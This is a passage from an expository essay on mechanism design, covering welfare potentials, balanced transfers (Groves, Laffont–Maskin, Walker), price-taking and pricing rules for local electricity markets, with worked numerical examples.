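The two conditions together restrict $W$ itself. Add up the $O_i$ over all $n$ players. Each payoff $u_j$ appears in every one of these totals except $O_j$, so it appears $n-1$ times, and

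$$\sum_i O_i=(n-1)\sum_j u_j=(n-1)W .$$

If $W$ is an exact potential, $O_i$ does not depend on $s_i$. Therefore

$$W(s)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}O_i(s_{-i}),$$

which is a sum of $n$ functions, each omitting one player's action. No part of $W$ can depend irreducibly on the actions of all $n$ players at once.

This gives a test that needs only $W$, before anyone has thought about payments. Choose two strategies for each player, which makes $2^n$ profiles. Add $W$ at the profiles where an even number of players use their second strategy, and subtract it where an odd number do. A function that omits player $i$ takes the same value at two profiles that differ only in $i$'s strategy, and these two values enter with opposite signs, so they cancel. The whole sum must therefore be zero. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove that if the sum is zero for every choice of strategies, the function does split in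 the required way. For smooth payoffs, they give the equivalent condition

$$\frac{\partial^n W}{\partial s_1\,\partial s_2\cdots\partial s_n}=0 .$$

This rules out more when players have more strategies. With three players and two strategies each, $W$ consists of eight numbers that must satisfy one equation. With ten strategies each, it consists of 1,000 numbers that must satisfy 729 independent equations.

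Hwang and Rey-Bellet asked which games become zero-sum if we subtract from each payoff something that the player cannot influence. Every balanced game with a welfare potential is one of them, because subtracting $O_i/(n-1)$ from each player's payoff leaves remainders that sum to $W-W=0$. A game in which each player gains exactly what the group gains therefore has the same incentives as a zero-sum game, since the subtracted terms don't affect anyone's choice.

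With two players, the others' total for player 1 is just $u_2$, so if $W$ is an exact potential, player 1 cannot affect player 2's payoff. Likewise, player 2 cannot affect player 1's. Each payoff then depends only on that player's own action, so the players have no strategic interaction. The partnership fails the test on $W$, since 6 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −4 rather than 0. So payments between the partners that balance at every profile cannot make $W$ an exact potential, even if they depend on who worked.

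### Constructing the payoffs

The converse also holds. Suppose $W=\sum_i g_i(s_{-i})$, where each $g_i$ omits player $i$'s action, and give each player

$$u_i(s)=W(s)-(n-1)\,g_i(s_{-i}).$$

Player $i$ cannot influence the second term, so a deviation changes $u_i$ and $W$ by the same amount. The payoffs sum to $nW-(n-1)W=W$. The required payments are $p_i=v_i-u_i$.

Splitting $W$ into contributions from groups of players helps show which players gain at others' expense. A theorem of Takashi Ui, which *On the implementation of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2023) restates, describes all potential games this way. Each group has a term that depends only on its members' actions. A player's payoff is the sum of the terms of all the groups the player belongs to, and the potential is the sum of all the terms.

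Suppose, then, that a group of $m$ players creates value $\phi$. Every member should receive the whole of $\phi$, because each member's action affects it. But that pays out $m\phi$ when there is only $\phi$ to share, and the missing $(m-1)\phi$ has to come from someone whose own action doesn't affect $\phi$. The players outside the group qualify. If each of the $n-m$ outsiders pays

$$\frac{m-1}{n-m}\,\phi ,$$

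the accounts balance and nobody's incentives change. A group that includes everyone has no outsiders to charge, which is why an interaction among all $n$ players cannot fit.

The charges can be large. With ten players, if nine form a group, the one outsider must pay eight times what the group creates.

### A three-player example

Three neighbours each choose whether to take part in a project, with $a_i=1$ for taking part and $a_i=0$ for staying out. Taking part costs 0.5. Every pair that takes part creates a value of 1, half of it for each member. Total welfare is

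$$W=a_1a_2+a_1a_3+a_2a_3-0.5(a_1+a_2+a_3).$$

Without payments, each neighbour gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when all three take part. If one leaves, all three get 0, so the one who leaves loses 0.5 while $W$ falls from 1.5 to 0.

Now add one rule. Whenever two neighbours take part, the third pays each of them 0.5, whether or not the third takes part too. With $j$ and $k$ as the other two players, player $i$'s payoff becomes

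$$u_i=a_ia_j+a_ia_k-a_ja_k-0.5a_i .$$

| Who takes part | Payoffs without payments | Net payments received | Payoffs with payments | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 | −0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |

When all three take part, each pays 1 and receives 1, so the payments cancel. If player 3 leaves, player 3's payoff falls from 0.5 to −1, a drop of 1.5 that equals the fall in $W$. The other two players' payoffs still total 1.

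The others' payoffs do not always stay put individually. Suppose only player 1 takes part and player 2 joins. Player 2 gains 0.5, and so does $W$. Player 1 gains 1 and player 3 loses 1, so their total stays at −0.5. In general,

$$O_i=u_j+u_k=2a_ja_k-0.5(a_j+a_k),$$

which does not contain $a_i$.

The general construction gives the same payoffs. Take $g_i=a_ja_k-0.25(a_j+a_k)$. The three $g_i$ sum to $W$, and $W-2g_i$ is the payoff above.

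This scheme needs some way to hold people to it. A neighbour who stays out while the other two take part gets −1, but would have got 0 if they had never agreed to the rule.

If there is an extra benefit of 1 when all three take part, $W$ becomes 2.5 at that profile and stays the same elsewhere. No balanced payments can then make $W$ the potential. If they could, the three $O_i$ would sum to $2W$ at every profile. We can add these equations for the profiles where one or three neighbours take part and subtract them for the profiles where none or two do. The left side is then 0, because each $O_i$ depends only on the other two actions, so every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. But the right side is 2 × (2.5 − 1.5 − 0 − 0) = 2, so the equations cannot all hold.

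Each neighbour has the right incentive only if they receive the whole extra benefit. That takes 3 in total, but the project supplies only 1, so a treasury could pay the other 2 whenever all three take part. $W$ is then an exact potential, and the accounts balance if the treasury counts as a fourth party. This doesn't contradict the result about $n$-way interactions, because the treasury makes no choice, so $W$ has no interaction among all four parties.

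The neighbours could also each pay the treasury a fixed fee of ⅔. When all three take part, the fees exactly cover the 2 that the treasury pays out. At every other profile the treasury keeps the 2, so the budget balances only at the best outcome. A fixed fee does not affect incentives, so $W$ remains an exact potential. Holmstrom gives a similar role to a principal outside the team, who runs an incentive scheme that does not balance the team's budget.

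### Reported preferences

The same restriction appears in a related economic problem, where a planner must choose the level of a public good without knowing how much people value it. In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) let person $i$ value a level $K$ at $v_i(K,\theta_i)$, where only $i$ knows the number $\theta_i$. Everyone announces a number, the planner picks the level $d(\theta)$ that maximises the sum of the values implied by the announcements, and person $i$ receives a transfer $t_i(\theta)$. Laffont and Maskin look for transfers that make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others announce.

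They prove that, with differentiable valuations and each $\theta_i$ drawn from an interval, the transfers must have the form

$$t_i(\theta)=\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(d(\theta),\theta_j)+h_i(\theta_{-i}),$$

where $h_i$ is any smooth function of the others' announcements. These are Groves transfers, after Theodore Groves. Balance requires $\sum_i t_i=0$ for every set of announcements. They show that some choice of the $h_i$ achieves this if and only if

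$$\sum_i\frac{\partial^{\,n-1}}{\partial\theta_{-i}}\left[\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial K}(d(\theta),\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta_i}\right]=0 ,$$

where $\partial\theta_{-i}$ means differentiating once with respect to everyone else's announcement.

The formula looks forbidding, but it is the condition on $W$ in another form. Let $V(\theta)$ be the sum of the announced values at the chosen level. Adding up the transfers gives $(n-1)V+\sum_i h_i=0$, so

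$$V(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i h_i(\theta_{-i}).$$

$V$ must be a sum of functions that each omit one person's announcement, and so its $n$-th mixed derivative must be zero.

With two people, this is impossible if each person's announcement always affects the level chosen. Raising $\theta_1$ changes $V$ at a rate that depends on $K$, and $K$ depends on $\theta_2$, so $V$ contains an interaction between the two announcements.

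With three or more people there is an exception, which Laffont and Maskin credit to Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*. Let $v_i=\theta_iK-K^2/2$, so that $\theta_i$ is the level person $i$ would like best. The planner chooses the average of the announcements, and

$$V=\frac{(\theta_1+\cdots+\theta_n)^2}{2n}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives only products of two announcements. Three people can therefore balance their payments, but two can't.

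Suppose the announcements are 6, 3 and 0. The planner chooses $K=3$, and the three values are 13.5, 4.5 and −4.5, which sum to 13.5. If we split $V$ symmetrically among the three $h_i$, the transfers are −1.5, 3 and −1.5, so the people who announced 6 and 0 each pay 1.5 to the person who announced 3.

Other valuations fail for any number of people. For $v_i=K-\theta_iK^2$, $V$ is proportional to $1/(\theta_1+\cdots+\theta_n)$, and its mixed derivatives are never zero. Laffont and Maskin listed several more valuations that fail and conjectured that the quadratic case was the only nontrivial one that permits balance.

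The conjecture fails for four people. Let their valuations be $v_i=\theta_iK-K^{3/2}/6$ with positive $\theta_i$, and let $\Theta$ be the sum of their announcements. The planner chooses $K=\Theta^2$, and $V=\Theta^3/3$. Each term in the expansion of $\Theta^3$ contains at most three different announcements, so $V$ has no four-way interaction and balanced transfers exist. Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant strategy mechanisms*, proved that balance is possible exactly when the valuations come from solving a polynomial of order less than $n-1$. Here the polynomial is the planner's rule $K=\Theta^2$, whose order, 2, is less than $n-1=3$.

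In the neighbours' project, people choose actions that everybody can see, and $W$ is a known function of those actions. In Laffont and Maskin's model, people instead choose announcements, and the same transfer rule has to work for every set of preferences they might have.

Under Groves transfers, when a person changes their announcement, their payoff changes by as much as the sum of their true value and the others' *announced* values. This equals the change in total welfare if the others are honest, but not in general otherwise. In the quadratic example, suppose person 1 announces 9 instead of 6. If the others are honest, $K$ rises from 3 to 4, and person 1's payoff and total welfare both fall by 1.5. If person 3 has announced 3 instead of the true 0, $K$ rises from 4 to 5, and person 1's payoff still falls by 1.5 but total welfare falls by 4.5. So true welfare is not an exact potential of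 the announcement game, even when the transfers balance and honesty is the best choice for everyone.

Several results show how rare the balanced cases are. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, proved that, over a broad class of preferences, any mechanism that nobody can manipulate misses the optimum almost everywhere. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result to ordinary exchange economies, which have no public good. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) shows that if a mechanism without randomness balances its budget and makes honesty a dominant strategy, it must ignore the preferences of one person, who collects what the others pay. That person has the same role as the treasury in the neighbours' project.

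Economists have avoided these results by requiring less than dominance. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) describes transfers, due to Arrow and to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, that are efficient and balanced but make honesty best only on average, given beliefs about the others. People may still prefer not to take part, as the neighbour who ends up with −1 would. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a scheme for dividing a resource in which each agent proposes a complete allocation and pays a penalty if it is inconsistent with the other proposals. The scheme balances its budget and has a unique Nash equilibrium, which maximises the sum of the agents' values. Making an equilibrium efficient requires the right incentives only at that profile, whereas a welfare potential requires them at every profile.

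## Prices that no single player can change

In a shop with fixed prices, one customer's purchase doesn't change what the other customers pay. If the price also equals the cost of supplying one more unit, nobody else gains or loses, so total welfare rises by the amount the buyer gains. Fabi and colleagues use this reasoning in a short proof that total welfare is a potential in their local electricity market.

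### Trading electricity with the neighbours

The households in the model can choose when to use some of their power, and many have solar panels, turbines or batteries. In each 15-minute period, each household either supplies power to the community or draws power from it. An operator calculates total supply $s$ and total demand $d$, pays sellers $r(s,d)$ per kilowatt-hour and charges buyers $c(s,d)$. The community trades the difference with the main grid at prices it cannot influence.

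Eight axioms restrict the payments. Payments may depend on how much the others trade but not on who they are, and households cannot gain by splitting one trade into several or merging several into one. The payment for two amounts together must then equal the sum of the payments for each, so payments are proportional to quantity, with one price for all sellers and one for all buyers. The other axioms require that sellers never receive more per unit than buyers pay, that the money collected covers the money paid out, and that no household does worse than it would by trading with the grid directly. They also require both prices to be positive, to fall when supply rises and rise when demand rises, and to depend only on the ratio of supply to demand.

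The operator starts with a price for power that households trade among themselves, which can be constant or follow a curve borrowed from cryptocurrency exchanges. Buyers then share the cost of any imports, and sellers share the income from any exports. In a shortage, if $M$ is what buyers pay for the local power and $\overline\lambda$ is the grid's selling price, the two prices are

$$c=\frac{M+\overline\lambda\,(d-s)}{d},\qquad r=\frac{M}{s}.$$

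In the earlier example, the grid buys at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells at 21, and the internal price is 15. When households offer 6 kilowatt-hours and want 10, sellers receive 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buyers pay an average of 17.4 cents, because 6 kilowatt-hours come from other households at 15 cents and 4 come from the grid at 21. When households offer 10 and want 6, buyers pay 15 cents. Sellers receive an average of 12.6 cents, because 6 kilowatt-hours go to other households at 15 cents and 4 go to the grid at 9.

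### The proof and its uses

A household's payoff is what it earns from selling power minus what it pays for power. It must meet its energy needs, so their value never varies. $W$ is then the community's income from the grid minus its payments to the grid.

The proof of their Proposition 5 assumes exact budget balance and a condition that they call atomicity: when any one household changes its strategy, the prices $r$ and $c$ stay the same. They justify this by supposing that the population is large. Balance makes the payoffs $\pi_i$ sum to $W$. If household $n$ changes its strategy, every other household trades the same amounts at the same prices, so its payoff doesn't change. Only one term is left in the sum of the changes:

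$$\Delta W=\sum_i\Delta\pi_i=\Delta\pi_n .$$

This is the welfare identity with the others' total payoff held fixed in the simplest way, by holding each of the other payoffs fixed.

It follows that any strategy profile that maximises $W$ is an equilibrium. Fabi and colleagues also prove the converse, that every equilibrium maximises $W$, but for that they need two more axioms, the one about doing no worse than the grid and the one about how prices respond to supply and demand. (Their main text credits balance and atomicity with the converse, but their appendix derives only the first direction from those two assumptions.)

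They use the result mainly for computation, because finding an equilibrium directly would mean solving a long-run planning problem for every household, with each solution depending on all the others. They sort the households into representative types, list some good daily plans for each type, and find the mixture of plans that maximises $W$. Each household draws a plan from its type's mixture and adjusts it to the nearest one it can carry out. In a simulation of 1,000 households based on Paris data, this left the community 42% better off than trading with the grid at its fixed tariffs.

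### What the argument needs

The proof works in any game that meets three requirements at every unilateral deviation:

- The deviator's action has no direct effect on what the others' outcomes are worth to them.
- Every price that the other players face stays the same.
- The payments still cover the outside cost, so the deviator's extra payment equals the extra real cost.

Fixed prices and balanced books aren't enough to make $W$ a potential function when one player's action directly affects another's payoff. Suppose a baker buys coal at 5 a sack, which is what it costs to supply, and the smoke from each sack does 2 of damage to the laundry next door. A sack worth 6 to the baker raises the baker's payoff by 1, but $W$ changes by 6 − 5 − 2 = −1. Direct effects don't arise in the electricity model because a household's payoff consists only of money, and because Fabi and colleagues assume for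 most of their analysis that the connection to the grid never reaches capacity. If it did, one household's imports could leave another without power.

The other two requirements together fix the price. If the others' payments don't change, the deviator must pay any extra cost in full.

### A price below the cost of the next unit

In the shortage example, buyers pay 17.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, but each additional kilowatt-hour from the grid costs 21 cents. If a household buys a second kilowatt-hour, the operator owes the grid 21 cents more. At an unchanged price, the household would pay only 17.4 cents more, leaving the operator 3.6 cents short.

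The operator's rule avoids this by spreading the larger bill over 11 kilowatt-hours, which raises the price to 195/11, or about 17.73 cents. The household that bought more pays an extra 18.05 cents, and the other buyers together pay an extra 2.95 cents for the same 9 kilowatt-hours. These add up to 21 cents, which covers the increase in the bill, but one household's purchase has changed the price.

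In general, if a further unit costs $\lambda$ from outside and buyers pay $c$ for each of $d$ units, balance requires the price to rise by

$$\frac{\lambda-c}{d+1}$$

when someone buys one more. The rise is smaller in a larger market, though more buyers then pay it. It is zero only if $c=\lambda$. A price below the outside marginal cost therefore cannot both balance the budget and stay fixed.

The two assumptions of Proposition 5 can both hold in a shortage only if buyers pay 21 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sellers then also receive 21, because 84 of the buyers' 210 cents go to the grid and the remaining 126 are for 6 kilowatt-hours. In a surplus, both prices must be 9. One of the axioms does set the buyers' price at 21 in a shortage and the sellers' price at 9 in a surplus, and the proof that every equilibrium maximises $W$ uses these values. But the payment formula gives 17.4 and 12.6 for these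 two prices, which contradicts the axiom.

This difference can change what households do. Suppose the shortage occurs in the evening, and that at night there is no local supply and the grid charges 18 cents. A household that moves its one kilowatt-hour from evening to night saves the community 21 − 18 = 3 cents. Under the formula, the household would save 17.4 cents in the evening but pay 18 at night, so it would lose 0.6 cents by moving and has no reason to do so. Its payoff and $W$ would change in opposite directions, so $W$ is not a potential under that rule, and the community can be stuck at an equilibrium that doesn't maximise $W$. If the evening price were 21 cents, the household would gain the same 3 cents as the community.

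Averaging the price splits the gain from local trade equally between buyers and sellers. In this shortage, local trade is worth 72 cents compared with every household dealing with the grid separately, so each side gains 36 cents. At a price of 21, the sellers would gain all 72 cents, and the buyers would do no better than with the grid.

### How much exact invariance rules out

A price that equals the outside marginal cost also has to equal it after a player deviates. If households offer 10 kilowatt-hours and want 10, buying one more unit costs the community 21 cents because the unit must be imported, but buying one fewer brings in only 9 cents because the spare unit goes to the grid. No single price matches both. Fabi and colleagues point out that a planner would mostly try to match local supply with local demand to avoid the gap between the grid's buying and selling prices, so the best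 outcome tends to lie close to the point where the requirement fails.

The same holds for any outside cost. If a buyer's price stays at $p$ and total payments equal total cost, then supplying that buyer with $q$ more units must cost exactly $pq$ more. Apart from fixed charges, the cost per unit must therefore be constant over the range that a single buyer can reach.

If the number of players is finite, requiring invariance at every strategy profile is even stronger, because we can get from any profile to any other by changing one player's strategy at a time. If no other player can change the price a given player faces, then the others cannot change it together either. With no direct effects, each player's payoff then depends only on that player's own strategy, so $W$ is trivially an exact potential.

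In a community that is always short of power, for example, everyone buys and sells at the grid's 21 cents, so no single household can change the price. But in the market that Fabi and colleagues want to study, the households together do move the price, and one of their axioms requires it to respond to supply and demand. Atomicity can therefore hold only approximately there, unless the population is infinite.

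### A price that ignores only one's own choice

It is much easier to give each player a price that depends only on the other players' actions. *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations* (Walker, 1981) uses such prices to finance a public good. In a Lindahl allocation, each person pays a personal price per unit of the good. These prices add up to the good's unit cost, and everyone wants the same amount at their own price.

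In Walker's mechanism, each person $i$ announces a request $r_i$, which may be negative, and the amount provided is the sum $x$ of the requests. With three people and a unit cost of 12, the personal prices are

$$p_1=4+r_3-r_2,\qquad p_2=4+r_1-r_3,\qquad p_3=4+r_2-r_1.$$

Each person pays their price times $x$. No one's price depends on their own request, and the prices always sum to 12, so the payments cover the cost whatever people request.

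In *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) tested it with three people who value the good at $22x-x^2$, $16x-x^2$ and $28x-x^2$. Total welfare is $W=54x-3x^2$, which is highest at $x=9$. In equilibrium the requests are −1, 5 and 5, and the prices are 4, −2 and 10. Each person, taking their own price as given, wants 9 units. For example, person 1's marginal value, $22-2x$, equals their price of 4 when $x=9$.

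Now let person 1 raise their request from −1 to 0, so that the amount provided rises to 10.

| | Price before | Payoff before | Price after | Payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 81 | 4 | 80 |
| Person 2 | −2 | 81 | −1 | 70 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 243 | 12 | 240 |

Person 1 loses 1 but $W$ falls by 3, so $W$ is not an exact potential, even though person 1's own price didn't change and the budget balanced throughout.

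Part of the reason is that the prices of persons 2 and 3 changed. Person 2 pays 10 more because of the higher price, and person 3 pays 10 less. These changes cancel because the three prices always sum to 12 and one of them is fixed. Their combined loss of 2 comes from the public good itself. They already had the amount they wanted at their old prices, and each would have lost 1 from the extra unit even if those prices had stayed the same. So the mechanism also fails the requirement about direct effects.

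The price changes also leave the game without any exact potential. Person 2's request changes person 1's marginal payoff by −2 through the value of the good and by +1 through the price, for a total of −1. Person 1's request changes person 2's marginal payoff by −2 − 1 = −3. A game with smooth payoffs has an exact potential only if these two effects are equal. If everyone paid 4 per unit, both effects would be −2 and the game would have an exact potential, though it would not be $W$.

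Away from equilibrium, a player can gain a lot from a move that makes the group worse off. Suppose everyone starts with a request of 0 and person 3 moves first. At a price of 4, person 3 requests 12 units, gains 144, and raises $W$ from 0 to 216. Person 1 now faces a price of 16, wants only 3 units, and requests −9 to bring the total down to 3. Person 1 gains 81, and $W$ falls by 81.

 

Play did not settle down in the laboratory either, when Van Essen and colleagues had nine groups of three use the mechanism for 40 rounds. The average request was 3.9 away from its equilibrium value in the first ten rounds and 4.4 away in the last ten. The groups' average surplus in the last ten rounds was 100, out of a possible 243. Groups using a rival mechanism, designed by Kim, reached 186, but that mechanism's budget balances only in equilibrium.

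Healy and Yang, in *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, explain why this is hard to repair. In any mechanism for financing a public good, we can write a person's tax as the amount provided times a personal price that doesn't depend on their own message, plus an extra charge or subsidy. Walker's mechanism has no extra term. Healy and Yang cite a theorem of Healy and Mathevet that no mechanism in which each person sends a single number can have efficient equilibria, leave nobody worse off than without it, and be stable, meaning that messages converge as people keep adjusting them.

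### Where price-taking comes from

Atomicity has a long history in economics. Makowski and Ostroy (1992), in *General Equilibrium and Market Socialism*, point out that the standard theory of markets, which goes back to Léon Walras, assumes that households and firms take prices as given but doesn't formally explain why. Economists who justify the assumption usually appeal to large numbers of people trading identical goods. But the theory also applies to two people exchanging two goods, where either person could change the price.

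If everyone treats prices as fixed, the equilibrium is efficient, whether or not anyone has monopoly power. In the 1930s Oskar Lange used this result to argue for market socialism. The managers of state firms would be able to influence prices, so he proposed that a planning board instruct them to act as if they couldn't.

Makowski and Ostroy object that people may not want to follow such a rule, and give the example of a worker who supplies a large amount of labour. Suppose the first three units of work produce 10, 8 and 6, and the effort for each unit lowers the worker's payoff by 3. A price-taking worker supplies all three units at a wage of 6, the product of the last unit, and gets a payoff of 18 − 9 = 9. By supplying only two units, the worker raises the wage to 8 and gets 16 − 6 = 10. The worker gains 1, the firm's profit falls from 6 to 2, and $W$ falls by 3.

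They therefore want to derive price-taking from the economy. They call an equilibrium perfectly competitive when nobody can change the market-clearing prices by altering their own demand or supply. This usually requires a great many small traders, but some markets with few traders also qualify.

Ostroy (1980), in *The No-Surplus Condition as a Characterization of Perfectly Competitive Equilibrium*, identified such equilibria by what each person leaves for the rest. When payoffs are in money, let $V(N)$ be the highest total welfare that the whole group $N$ can reach, and $V(N\setminus i)$ the highest that the others can reach without person $i$. The condition is

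$$u_i=V(N)-V(N\setminus i)\quad\text{for every } i.$$

When no single player can change prices, each person's payoff equals what their presence adds to total welfare, and the others would do just as well without them. Makowski and Ostroy call this full appropriation. They reason that if nobody has bargaining power, each person's trading partners must have equally good alternatives, and so would lose nothing if that person left.

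The baker from the opening section, who makes a loaf for 2 and sells it to a customer who values it at 5, has no such competition. The trade creates 3 and needs both people, so each of them adds 3, but there is only 3 to share. At any price, at least one of them receives less than they add and has a reason to bargain. Treating a price of 3 as fixed, for example, means assuming that neither of them tries to change it.

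If there is a second baker with the same cost, the customer still adds 3, but neither baker adds anything, because the other could supply the loaf. At a price of 2, the customer gets 3 and each baker gets 0, so everyone receives what they add. A baker who asked for more would lose the sale to the other, so competition between them fixes the price.

In the electricity example, the averaged price fails this condition for both sellers and buyers. A seller of one kilowatt-hour saves the community 21 cents but receives 15, while a buyer of one costs the community 21 cents but pays 17.4. The six sellers together receive 36 cents less than they contribute, which pays for the ten buyers' discount. At a price of 21 cents, sellers would receive what they save the community and buyers would pay what they cost it, as long as no single household could turn the shortage into a surplus.

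Makowski and Ostroy (1995), in *Appropriation and Efficiency*, reformulate the theorem that competitive markets are efficient for people who can set prices and open new markets. Efficiency then depends on full appropriation and on a further condition that rules out coordination failures in the choice of which goods to produce. They also treat effects that work through prices as an important possible source of market failure. In standard theory, such effects are harmless because a price change only moves money from one person to another, but the worker above had a reason to work less because of such a transfer.

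Full appropriation is also closely related to a way of designing payments, as *Appropriation In A Competitive Theory Of Value* (Makowski and Ostroy, 2012) shows. One version of the Groves transfers, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, gives each person exactly $V(N)-V(N\setminus i)$. With one baker, it has to pay out 6 when the trade creates only 3, so a treasury must supply the rest. With two bakers, the payoffs add up to 3 and the budget balances. Fabi and colleagues reject this mechanism for their electricity market partly because it generally runs a deficit, though it wouldn't run one under the no-surplus condition.

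Full appropriation is still not the same as having $W$ as a potential. The no-surplus condition compares the best outcome with the best that the others could arrange without one person, changing their plans if necessary, whereas the definition of a potential keeps their strategies fixed. Suppose the customer has chosen to buy from the first baker at a price of 2, and that baker withdraws. If the customer's choice stays the same, there is no loaf and $W$ falls by 3, while the baker loses nothing. If the customer can turn to the second baker, neither $W$ nor the first baker's payoff changes.

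## When each price effect is small but many people feel it

In a community of 1,000 households, one household's purchase barely moves the price. Fabi and colleagues call this effect negligible and conclude that $W$ is a potential. But $W$ is an exact potential only if a change in one household's purchase leaves the others' total payoff unchanged, and a price change of 0.005 cents per unit adds up to 5 cents over 1,000 units.

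Suppose player $i$ deviates and the price changes by $\Delta p$, while the others buy and sell the same amounts as before. A player who buys $z_j$ units (a negative number for a seller) loses $z_j\,\Delta p$, so

$$\Delta O_i=-\Delta p\sum_{j\neq i}z_j .$$

The effect on the others is therefore the price change times their net purchases. In a larger market the price change is smaller, but the net purchases may be larger.

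### A closed market with one price

If the players trade only with one another, every unit someone buys is a unit someone else sells, so the others' net purchases equal the deviator's net sales, however large the market is.

Suppose 100 units change hands, and a household that sells one of them offers slightly more, which lowers the price by 0.1 cents. The buyers pay 10 cents less in total and the other sellers receive 9.9 cents less, so buyers and other sellers together gain 0.1 cents. The people who buy the small extra amount value it at about what they pay, so it adds almost nothing to this gain. In a market ten times as large, the same offer lowers the price by about 0.01 cents. The buyers again pay 10 cents less, the other sellers receive 9.99 cents less, and the combined gain is 0.01 cents.

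The deviation moves about 10 cents from sellers to buyers in both markets, so it affects other people just as much in the larger one. Their total welfare hardly changes because the gains and losses almost cancel. This cancellation makes $W$ nearly a potential when every trader is small, and it depends on buyers and sellers facing the same price.

### An energy pool that charges the average price

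An energy community also trades with the grid, and its buyers and sellers can face different prices. Suppose a pool's buyers want 100 units and local households supply 50 of them at 20 cents each. The pool imports the other 50 at 30 cents, and every buyer pays the average, 25 cents. If the grid buys surplus power at 10 cents, this pricing follows the mid-market rate, which sets the local price halfway between the grid's buying and selling prices.

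Now one buyer gives up a unit. The pool imports 49 units instead of 50, and its total bill falls from 2,500 cents to 2,470. That buyer saves 25 cents. The other buyers paid 2,475 cents for their 99 units and now pay 2,470, so together they save 5 cents. $W$ rises by 30 cents, less what the unit was worth to the buyer who gave it up.

| | Demand 100, local supply 50 | Demand 1,000, local supply 500 |
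|---|---|---|
| Fall in the buyers' price | 0.0505 cents | 0.0050 cents |
| Units the other buyers still buy | 99 | 999 |
| Their total saving | 5 cents | 5 cents |

In the larger pool the price moves a tenth as much, but the other buyers still save 5 cents in total. The pool pays the grid 30 cents less and collects only 25 cents less from the buyer, so the other buyers save the 5-cent difference whatever the size of the pool. In a closed market the sellers' loss would offset this saving, but here the sellers still receive 20 cents a unit.

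Sellers also affect the other households. When a household supplies one more unit, it receives 20 cents and the pool avoids importing a unit at 30 cents, so the buyers together gain 10 cents.

Changing the internal price changes the size of this effect but not how it scales. Fabi and colleagues compare several rules from the literature. Under the supply-demand ratio rule, the sellers' price falls from 30 cents to 10 as local supply grows relative to demand. Bill sharing divides the grid's bill among the buyers and pays the sellers nothing in a shortage. With demand of 100 and local supply of 50, the rules compare as follows, in cents per unit.

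| Rule | Sellers receive | Buyers pay | Others' gain when a buyer gives up a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-market rate | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Supply-demand ratio | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Bill sharing | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Grid's selling price for everyone | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The last column is always 30 cents minus the buyers' price, which is also the gap a corrective tax would have to close. Prices depend only on the ratio of supply to demand, so doubling the whole community leaves this gap unchanged.

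The welfare loss also grows in proportion to the size of the pool. Suppose each of the 100 units is worth 27 cents to a different buyer, and local power costs nothing to produce. At a price of 25 cents every buyer gains 2 cents, so everyone buys, and $W$ is 2,700 − 1,500 = 1,200 cents. If 50 of them did not buy, the pool would import nothing and $W$ would be 50 × 27 = 1,350 cents. The equilibrium loses 150 cents, or 11.1% of the maximum. In a pool ten times as large, it loses 1,500 cents out of 13,500, again 11.1%.

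### When one household tips the balance

Charging everyone the grid's selling price removes each member's effect on others while the pool is importing power. When the pool stops importing, the price drops to the lower rate at which the grid buys power. *Achieving Social Optimality for Energy Communities via Dynamic NEM Pricing* (2022) describes a common tariff of this kind, called net energy metering. In the version in *Threshold Pricing for Distributed Scheduling of Flexible Demands in Energy Communities* (2026), the lower rate already applies when net imports are exactly zero.

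Suppose a pool sets one price for all its members, 30 cents a unit when it imports and 10 cents when it doesn't. Demand is 100 units and local supply is 99, so the pool imports one unit and the price is 30 cents. If one household then sells a unit from its battery, the pool no longer needs to import, and the price drops to 10 cents for everyone.

The buyers together pay €20 less and the other sellers receive €19.80 less, so buyers and other sellers combined gain 20 cents. The household gets 10 cents for a unit that saved the pool 30 cents. If using the battery costs 15 cents in wear, the household won't sell, although selling would raise $W$ by 15 cents.

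In a pool ten times as large, one unit can still lower the price by the same 20 cents. Ten times as much money then moves between buyers and sellers, and the others again gain a net 20 cents. So at this point even the price effect doesn't shrink as the pool grows.

The mid-market rate avoids the jump because both of its prices approach 20 cents as the pool approaches balance. The household would then receive 20 cents for its unit, still 10 cents less than the pool saves.

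### What Cournot firms jointly maximise

Economists call competition in quantities Cournot competition. Monderer and Shapley found its exact potential for linear demand and asked what the firms jointly maximise, but they had no answer. The rule about net purchases provides one.

Let the price be $a-bQ$, where $Q$ is total output, and let firm $i$ produce $q_i$ at cost $C_i(q_i)$. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand*, measure total welfare as the area under the demand curve minus the firms' costs:

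$$W=aQ-\tfrac b2Q^2-\sum_iC_i(q_i).$$

This counts the consumers' gains, although consumers make no strategic choices here and simply buy at the market price.

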